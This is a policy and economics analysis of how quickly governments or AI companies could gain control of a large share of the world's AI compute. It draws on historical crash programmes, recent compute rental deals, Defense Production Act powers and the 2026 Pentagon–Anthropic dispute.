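- General Electric and Ford received an order on 16 April for 50,000 machines by 13 July. They finished about six weeks late, at the end of August, although they had chosen a simple design that was easy to build.
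- Philips received an order on 8 April for 43,000 machines by the end of December. The government cancelled 30,700 of them at the end of August because it had enough.

Car companies went from a contract to tens of thousands of finished ventilators in under five months, far faster than Ford got Willow Run working. They were assembling existing products in existing buildings, and their main difficulty was finding enough parts. But most of the ventilators arrived too late for the first wave of hospital admissions, which had peaked in April.

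### How the programmes compare

The table measures time from the Army's takeover for the Manhattan Project, from Kennedy's speech for Apollo, from the launch of Warp Speed, and from late March 2020 for ventilators. For the two pandemic programmes, it uses the dates of contracts, which come well before the payments. Their shares of GDP are based on total commitments in 2020.

| Programme | Time to half of peak spending | Time to peak | Peak share of GDP | Main scarce input |
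|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 15 months | 24 months | 0.4% | plants to make uranium and plutonium |
| Apollo | 2–3 years | 4–5 years | 0.4% (all of NASA 0.8%) | time for design and testing |
| Operation Warp Speed | about 2 months | 2–3 months | under 0.1% | factory capacity, materials and skilled staff |
| Ventilator orders | under 1 month | under 1 month | about 0.01% | parts |

The 2020 programmes moved faster mainly because they were small and could use existing factories and suppliers. Redirecting AI chips that are already running is more like these cases than like the Manhattan Project.

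### AI spending has already passed both peaks

AI companies now spend far more, relative to the economy, than NASA or the Manhattan Project did at their peaks. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI estimates is about 3% of American GDP. This is nearly four times NASA's peak share and more than seven times the Manhattan Project's. According to the spreadsheet *Project Apollo 1960*, the entire Apollo programme would cost $655 billion if scaled to the size of today's economy. At $1 trillion a year, AI investment would reach that total in about eight months.

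This comparison slightly overstates AI spending because the $1 trillion is a worldwide figure. If the United States accounts for 72% of it, the same as its share of AI compute since 2022, American spending is a little over 2% of GDP. That is still more than all federal research and development spending at its 1964 peak, which Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* puts at 1.86% of GDP.

A new government project on the scale of past ones would therefore add little to AI spending. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that 0.4% of American GDP is about $122 billion a year and 0.8% is about $244 billion. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If total AI spending grows at that rate from $1 trillion, it will rise by $122 billion in under three months and by $244 billion in about five.

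The same sums can be expressed in H100e. Buyers will have acquired about 30 million H100e in 2026 for somewhat less than $1 trillion, including the buildings and power equipment. At that price, $122 billion buys about 4 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the compute running at the end of the year, and $244 billion buys about a fifth. A project that started with no compute would therefore remain below the 25% threshold even after a year of spending at NASA's peak share. The price would also rise if a new buyer of this size entered a market where chips were already scarce.

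Pooling existing compute offers much more. A government that combined the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025 would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI and passed the 25% threshold without buying any chips. Berg and Ho similarly estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The Manhattan Project did the same on a small scale when it took 70 machine tools from a failing aircraft factory rather than wait months for new ones.

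Spending could exceed 3% of GDP in an emergency, as the United States devoted more than a third of its output to war in 1944. But while chip factories are running at full capacity, extra spending mostly affects who gets their chips. A national project today would therefore gain most from taking over compute that others have built or ordered.

How much a crash programme would concentrate compute depends on what sort of project the government wants. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that the United States should copy Apollo's openness and spread AI widely through society. They propose funding education, civilian uses, energy and several competing lines of research. Such a programme might cost as much as the Manhattan Project while leaving compute about as scattered as it is now.

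### The programmes that failed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they succeeded, so they may give too optimistic a picture of what governments can do. The American aircraft programme of 1917 also had money and urgency, but delivered only a small fraction of the planes its planners had promised. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help build an industry making oil substitutes from coal and shale. The target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, but the programme ended in 1986 after backing only a handful of plants. The Congressional Research Service blames falling energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

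German officials judged an atomic bomb feasible in early 1942, but decided that it would cost too much and take too long to affect the war. Japan could not keep its effort a high priority as shortages worsened, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Wellerstein thinks that delaying the American project by a few more months could easily have meant no bombs before an invasion of Japan or the end of the war.

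This is a serious objection to using 24 months as a forecast. A typical crash programme would probably take longer to reach its peak, and many would lose support before then. The objection matters less if the question is how fast a determined government could move, because the Manhattan Project did reach its peak in 24 months. Programmes that fail can also absorb resources quickly. Congress funded the 1917 aircraft programme, which later failed, within four months of the US entering the war.

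Even so, 24 months is not a strict lower limit. Historians have studied failed crash programmes less closely, and some may have absorbed money and materials faster than the Manhattan Project did. A compute project could also be quicker because it would start with working chips, while the Army had to build its plants from nothing. The Manhattan Project's timetable is a reasonable best case for building a new industry, but taking over an existing one may be much faster.

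## How fast could a company gather compute by contract or from its own divisions?

A company can gather compute within weeks if the chips are already running and whoever controls them agrees to give them up. In May 2026 Anthropic rented an entire data centre from a competitor and probably had access to it within a month. The data centre held only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Larger amounts take longer, because a company has to wait for new capacity or outbid other firms that want it.

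### Moving chips between divisions

A company can gather compute most quickly from its own fleet, since managers can reassign chips without negotiating with outsiders. They can also end a service in days. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 5 May 2026 xAI told customers it would shut down several Grok models on 15 May. One customer, which had just rebuilt its software around one of those models, vowed never to depend on xAI again.

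Meta is the best-known case of a company turning its compute toward frontier AI. Outside estimates suggest that its recommender systems still used about half of its chips in mid-2025. Late that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made frontier AI a priority and promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI thinks the lab's share of Meta's chips has probably grown since mid-2025, but nobody outside the company has measured by how much. Meta also signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, which suggests that it preferred renting more chips to taking many from its advertising business.

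Taking over all of Meta's running compute at the end of 2025 would have roughly doubled the laboratory's compute, from about 1 million to 1.8 million H100e, or 11 to 12% of the world's running compute. This assumes that four-fifths of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were running, the same share as in the world as a whole.

Meta would have put much of its advertising revenue at risk to get there. Meta credits better AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spent on Facebook in a year, and much of a 30% rise in the time they spent on Instagram video. Epoch guesses that several years of expanding these systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Meta could probably fall back on smaller, older recommenders and lose only part of that, so moving the first chips would cost it far less than moving the last.

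Google has more compute to reassign. Its chips made up about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so giving all of them to DeepMind might just have reached the 25% threshold. If Google had kept its contracts with outside cloud customers and shut down only its other products, DeepMind would have had roughly 15% of the world's total.

Google would find the cloud chips hard to take back. It agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its TPUv7 chips, equal to about 2.3 million H100e, under a contract with no clause for reclaiming them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). SemiAnalysis called this a structural mistake that left Google short of compute for training its own models. Google would also lose a great deal of income by breaking the agreement. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B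 for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services but pays only as Google delivers the capacity.

### Renting a rival's data centre

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic said it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis. It said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this would give it over 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. Neither company has published the exact start date. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over capacity, so some of the chips in the wider deal may have arrived later.

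Probably 20 to 25 million H100e were running worldwide that quarter, so Colossus 1 held a little over 1% of the total. It added almost a quarter to the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025.

Both companies had strong reasons to move quickly. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had chips to spare. Musk said it had already moved its training to Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to fill the older Colossus 1, where SpaceX had also struggled with a mix of chip types (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX was also about to go public and wanted to show investors a large AI customer.

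The deal soon grew to about 325,000 GPUs, including some at Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's June prospectus. By October, the two companies had signed a much larger agreement. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the terms each company disclosed.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
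| Total if the deal runs its full term | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side may first give notice | after three months | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest end, after 90 days' notice | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

Anthropic paid more to get compute quickly. If every GPU in the June deal cost the same, it was paying about $10 billion a year for Colossus 1. Epoch estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion, which SpaceX would recover in about 15 months at that rate, before paying for electricity and staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and said it cost "significantly more" than similar compute on multi-year contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

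Anthropic could also lose the capacity. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that this condition was not in the companies' announcement and may not be in the contract. The 90-day exit is a more definite risk because SpaceX can use it without giving a reason. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators it could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models.

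By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Taking back the chips would cost it a large part of that income unless it quickly found another tenant. SpaceX might still accept the loss if it thought Anthropic was about to win a race that mattered more to it than the rent.

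Few companies could repeat this deal on a much larger scale. To reach a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2026, a company would need roughly 34 data centres the size of Colossus 1. At the price Anthropic pays, they would cost about $350 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The price would also rise as the buyer ran out of owners with idle chips. Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of a 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026.

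### Contracts for capacity that does not exist yet

Companies can sign contracts for unfinished data centres as quickly as for running ones, but then they have to wait. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of the year, about eight months later. Under a similar agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, the first capacity will arrive in 2027, after a wait of at least eight months. The amounts are much larger, though. One gigawatt supports up to about a million H100e, three or four times as much as Colossus 1, although Amazon's Trainium chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest ones.

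Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. By November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, almost as much as the world was spending on AI chips and data centres a year. But only $70.7 billion, or 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half falls due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's near-term compute, which is much smaller.

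Some of the capacity may never arrive. In an earlier version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either included a right to cancel or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding money or a site. Nearly all of that spending was due after September 2027. One commitment of $34.9 billion, to the cloud company Lambda, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

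A buyer can also order chips from further up the supply chain. Anthropic has committed more than $160 billion to TPUs from Broadcom, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In autumn 2026 it also began a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the chips to put in them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic reserves data-centre space early but waits to commit to chips until it has a better idea of how many it needs. This protects it from committing to too many, but in a sudden race others might already have ordered the chips.

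These arrangements would make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute and also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these three companies might put their own needs first.

According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Musk said in November that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. He expected SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027. Ten gigawatts would support 10 to 12 million H100e, more than a quarter of all the compute running today. That share would fall to 10 to 12% by the time SpaceX finished building if the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in 2027.

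### Growing faster than everyone else

A company can also gain share without any sudden move, by adding compute faster than the rest of the world for several years. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together start with 20% of world compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Each year their share therefore grows by a third:

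share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The table shows how much of the new compute they would have to capture under the same assumptions. The calculation ignores chips that wear out.

| Year | Share of world compute at year's end | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
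| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The last two rows are hard to believe, since the two companies would be taking nearly every new chip, leaving few for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. Epoch calls the illustration naive and expects the companies' growth to slow as they run out of other firms' compute to absorb. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

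The timing also depends heavily on how fast the world total grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the two companies would need about three and a half years to double their share. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, closer to the recent pace, they would need about 18 months. The companies may also not keep up their own pace of growth. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year but OpenAI's only threefold, though each dollar buys more compute every year.

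A single company would take longer than a pair. If OpenAI's share grew by a third every year from its 11% at the end of 2025, it would reach 25% in just under three years and 50% in a little over five.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and will control most of the world's usable AI compute in 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. In Epoch's illustration, they reach half of new compute about a year later. Patel argues that each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the last, so whoever gets half of the new capacity soon has more compute than all the chips installed earlier.

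### Could one buyer take most of a year's chips?

In a more extreme case, one buyer might try to buy most of the chips produced in a year. Half of 2026's output, about 15 million H100e, would cost up to $500 billion, including buildings and power. A buyer that started with nothing and bought that half would end the year with 30% of all the AI compute ever sold. To end the year with half of all the compute ever sold, it would have to buy 83% of the year's output.

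No AI company could pay for this out of its income. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a tenth of the sum. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected capital spending of $770 billion for the hyperscalers combined, or about $150 billion each if divided evenly among the big five. That spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

Leasing $500 billion of compute over five years would cost $100 billion a year, before interest and the owner's profit. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and could reach $100 billion within a year if its spending kept quadrupling. But by then, half of a year's output would cost considerably more than $500 billion, and Anthropic would still be paying for the compute it already had.

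Someone must also lend the money to build the data centres that the company leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because its suppliers borrow against its promise to pay. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that earned little outside AI data centres. He competes with those companies, so he may have exaggerated, but a buyer trying to lease half of the world's new compute would need lenders to take an enormous risk on one customer.

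Other firms have also reserved much of the coming supply. A new buyer would have to pay them to give up their contracts, and a rival that expected a race might refuse at any price. Google and Amazon make their own chips and could keep them. Google's TPUs made up almost a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they were also a fifth of new output, and Google sold none, the buyer would need over 60% of everyone else's new chips to get half of the total output.

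Chipmakers also have good reason to refuse. If Nvidia sold most of its chips to one company, it would lose other customers to competing designs, and the favoured company could then demand lower prices. Nvidia would also lose much of its revenue if that company cut its orders. A large enough prepayment might persuade Nvidia to accept these risks for a year, but it would have to exceed what Nvidia's other customers are worth over many years.

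Competition law would probably do less to stop a rapid purchase than these commercial obstacles. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify regulators and wait at least 30 days, and an in-depth investigation can take a year or more. But firms can usually buy chips or rent cloud services in the ordinary course of business without such a review. A rival could sue a company for buying chips just to keep them from competitors, but the case would be hard to win. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), the sawmill Ross-Simmons accused Weyerhaeuser, a larger competitor, of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The US Supreme Court ruled that Ross-Simmons had to prove that the high bids made Weyerhaeuser sell its timber at a loss, and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover the loss later. Such cases take years, so a ruling might well come too late to stop the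 buyer.

A single company is therefore unlikely to take most of 2027's output without government help. Even Patel's forecast, which assumes rapid concentration, has OpenAI and Anthropic sharing half of new capacity by the end of that year. If they split it evenly, each would have a capture rate of 25%, which is a more realistic upper estimate for one company using commercial means alone.

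## How fast could a government take control of compute that already exists?

An American president could probably gain legal control of a large part of the world's AI compute within days. Using it for one project would take weeks or months longer, because the owners' staff would have to do most of the work. A court might intervene before they finished. No other government has enough compute on its own soil to reach even the 25% threshold.

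About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. If that share still holds, 25 to 29 million H100e are running there at the end of 2026. A government project would need about 35% of them to hold a quarter of world compute and about 69% to hold half. Merging the five leading developers' fleets would probably be enough for a quarter, but the government would also have to take chips from cloud customers or advertising systems to reach half.

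### The railways in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952

The US government took control of the country's railways at noon on 28 December 1917, two days after President Woodrow Wilson announced that it would. War freight had jammed the lines to the eastern ports. Wilson needed only a proclamation, because a law Congress passed in August 1916 let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Congress settled the owners' compensation only in March 1918, guaranteeing them their average operating income from the three years to June 1917. The government kept control of the railways until March 1920.

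Rail traffic did not improve until the spring after the takeover. In mid-January 1918 the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days to save coal and relieve the railways. The existing managers kept running the trains. In May the government removed the railway presidents from control and appointed federal managers, many of whom came from the same companies.

President Harry Truman moved even faster in 1952, during the Korean War. On the evening of 8 April, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the company presidents to stay and run them for the government. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night to challenge the seizure. On 29 April another judge, David Pine, ruled it illegal, and workers walked out within hours. An appeals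 court suspended Pine's ruling the next day, but on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners after 55 days under government control.

Wilson kept the railways for 26 months because Congress had authorized the seizure beforehand, whereas Truman relied mainly on the general powers of the presidency. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but government lawyers told the court that the Act's procedures were too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

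Even 55 days could be enough to matter in an AI race. Using 16-bit arithmetic, a project that ran 9.5 million H100e for that long at a third of their peak speed could do about 30 times as much computing as it took to train Grok 4, or almost 60 times as much using the faster 8-bit arithmetic. A court could make the government return the chips, but the project might keep the models it had trained and would certainly keep what its researchers had learned.

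### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the main law that lets a president direct American industry, is in force until 11 December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap spending bill extended it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

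Congress has usually renewed the Act, but let most of it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse covered the whole Gulf War, so President George H. W. Bush relied on older statutes that let the government place compulsory orders for military supplies. Those statutes also let the government take over the plant of a manufacturer that refuses an order, although a data centre may not count as such a plant.

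A long renewal could come with tighter limits. A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but confine its strongest powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, and Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The limits might not slow a president much in a race, since a president can declare a national emergency in a day.

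### Priority orders and allocations

Title I of the Act contains two powers that a government could use on compute. One is the priority order, which makes a company serve a government contract before its other customers. By a common estimate, the Pentagon places about 300,000 such orders a year. The Commerce Department runs the system and lets the Pentagon place orders itself, so an order doesn't need a new presidential decision. A company normally has two or three weeks to accept or reject an order, but officials can shorten this to hours in an emergency.

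An allocation order goes further, because it lets the government decide who gets a material, service or facility and on what conditions. In principle, the president could reserve a third of every cloud company's chips for one project. Governments rationed copper and aluminium this way in the Korean War but have hardly used the power since, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Both findings would be easy to defend for AI chips in 2026.

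The rules for priority orders give companies several grounds for refusal. They can reject an order for something they do not supply, or for something they make only for their own use and have not sold in the past two years. The second ground could protect much of the compute that Google and Meta use internally, but none of the compute that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud division rent out. The Commerce Department can override these grounds, but a company would then have a better case in court.

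A company that defies a valid order risks a $10,000 fine, and its executives risk a year in prison. If displaced customers sue a company for obeying, it has protection against damages. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a company that objected to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

Cost could limit priority orders more than the law does, because the government has to pay for what it orders. At the price Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, a quarter of the world's compute would cost about $350 billion a year. The Pentagon's entire fiscal 2027 budget request under the Act was about $30.4 billion, which would pay for about a month of that compute, and most of the request was for things like munitions, minerals and chemicals. An allocation order could avoid this problem by requiring cloud companies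 to rent their chips to a private developer, which would pay instead of the government.

### Voluntary agreements

Title VII of the Act lets competing companies make voluntary agreements to cooperate on a defence problem without breaking competition law. A president who wanted the leading developers to pool their compute could use it to protect them from lawsuits, including claims from customers whose contracts they broke to carry out the agreement in an emergency. This protection could help Google, for example, if it wanted to take back the TPUs it has promised Anthropic.

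The process begins with a finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. President Donald Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Officials must then consult the companies, hold meetings and publish the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. In 2020, almost five months passed between Trump's order delegating this power and a finished agreement on pandemic medical supplies.

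A government could do most of this work in advance. American shipping lines have a standing agreement under Title VII of the Defense Production Act to provide ships in stages when the military calls for them. A similar agreement for compute could cut the delay to days. The section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so companies could still use it if most of the Act lapsed on 11 December.

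### Emergency economic powers and new laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 can be used within a day but gives the government much less power. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. It could cut foreign customers off from American data centres, but it could not make the owners give the chips this freed up to a particular project. Courts have also become less willing to read the law broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had imposed under this law.

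The Communications Act of 1934 may provide a broader power. It lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, but government lawyers might argue that a data centre qualifies. No court has accepted that argument, and it would be a risky basis for a long takeover.

Courts would be least likely to block a takeover authorised by new legislation. Congress can act fast when it agrees. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day in March 1933 and the First War Powers Act 11 days after Pearl Harbor. The Second War Powers Act, which strengthened the president's power to allocate materials, took until late March 1942. If a statute expressly let the president take over AI data centres, the government would probably keep the chips while the owners argued over compensation, which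 the Constitution guarantees.

The table gives rough estimates based on these precedents. The estimates cover only the time from when officials decide to act until an order or agreement takes effect.

| Power | Time to legal effect | Best ground for a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | hours to three weeks | the company does not sell what the government ordered |
| Allocation order | days to weeks | the order goes beyond what Congress clearly authorized |
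| Voluntary agreement | about five months, or days if prepared in advance | officials skipped a required step |
| Emergency economic powers | one day | the property has no foreign interest |
| New statute | one day to four months | the compensation is too low |

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.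 This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Lawyers thought the strength of the threat depended on what the government demanded. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the government could clearly require Anthropic to serve it before other customers. It had a contestable case for removing the restrictions from the contract. The government could argue that Claude would be the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. The government would have had the most trouble making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the order might also violate freedom of speech.

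James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally supply. Baker doubts this because Congress could have written such a power into the Act but did not.

The same reasoning suggests that compute would be easier to commandeer than a model's behaviour. Amazon already rents chips to almost anyone, so the government would be ordering more of a service that Amazon already sells. But a court that accepted an order for 1% of Amazon's chips might still doubt that a 1950 law lets the president reassign a quarter of the world's AI compute. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows that it wants clear wording from Congress before it accepts a claim to that much power.

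Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government never invoked the Act. On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Federal judges have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that a threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only if Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

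On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", in the words of the decision quoted by MeriTalk. In September, a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

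Both courts were judging a designation rather than a seizure, but their timing suggests how long a seizure might last if the owner went to court. Anthropic got its injunction in 17 days, so an owner might get its chips back in two or three weeks. A judge might also let the government keep them for many months while the case went on, especially in wartime.

The dispute also tested whether a threat would work without a formal order. Baker observes that a government can get results in negotiations just by having a power available, and other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused to give way and lost its government business. A cloud company might be easier to persuade, because it would be selling computing time rather than giving up a founding principle.

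### From legal control to working control

A government has legal control of compute once it has the right to decide what the chips do, and working control once the chips are doing what it wants. To get from legal to working control, someone has to stop the old jobs, save the customers' data, change who has access, and load the project's software. The owners employ the people who know how to do this, so soldiers could occupy a data center in an afternoon and still be unable to start a training run. Google's TPUs, for instance, run on Google's own software, which few outsiders know how to manage at this scale.

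Wilson and Truman both kept the existing managers for this reason. A president today would also need the engineers, who could resign because Title I does not cover employment contracts. Even if they stayed, an owner could follow the letter of an order while moving as slowly as possible, and officials would struggle to tell obstruction from ordinary technical trouble.

A reasonable guess is that a government could take control of a quarter of the world's AI compute in one to three months if the owners cooperated. SpaceX and Anthropic expected to transfer Colossus 1 within a month, but its chips were largely free, and a government would usually be taking chips that were in use. A quarter of world compute is about 34 times the compute of Colossus 1, but transferring it need not take 34 times as long, because a government could transfer several sites at once if each had its own staff. If the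 owners resisted, it could take more than six months, and some of the capacity might never work properly.

A recent Dutch case shows how badly a takeover can go without cooperation. On 30 September 2025 the Netherlands used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's large factory in Dongguan, and the Chinese branch told its employees they could ignore instructions from headquarters. Carmakers that depended on the chips cut production. The order gave the Dutch government legal power over the company in a day, but the Chinese branch was still not obeying when the government suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks later.

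### Compute in other countries

An American order has the most force inside the United States, where it also applies to foreign owners. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has data centres in New Jersey and Finland. A US president could direct how the chips in New Jersey are used, but the Finnish government would have final authority over those in Finland.

American companies also own many chips abroad. A president could order Microsoft or Google to reassign them, and the companies' engineers could often do so remotely. The host country could forbid this, cut the site's connections or take over the chips for its own use. It would have good reason to object if its hospitals, banks and universities used the same data centre. An allied government might agree in exchange for a share in the project, but negotiating that would take longer than issuing the order.

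These limits would not keep the United States below either threshold, because so much of the world's compute is on its territory. They matter if the government wants far more than half of the world's compute, and they matter much more to allied governments, which could seize every AI chip within their borders and still have a smaller project than a leading American company.

### China's command over its own compute

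The Chinese government could give orders faster than the American one and would face little resistance from courts. Under China's National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the legislature can declare a mobilization, after which the state can requisition civilian property. If the threat is immediate, the government and the military leadership can begin before the committee declares a mobilization, reporting to it as they do so. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom already run many of the country's data centres.

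China's government often does not need a formal law to direct companies. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market and cancel their existing orders. A government that can stop companies from buying chips they want could probably also make them lend it the chips they already own. It might gain legal control in only days, and owners would be less likely to obstruct the transfer than in the United States.

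China has much less compute to take over, however. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even counting smuggled chips, a complete takeover by the Chinese government would have produced a project only about as large as OpenAI's, and it would have halted every other use of AI chips in the country.

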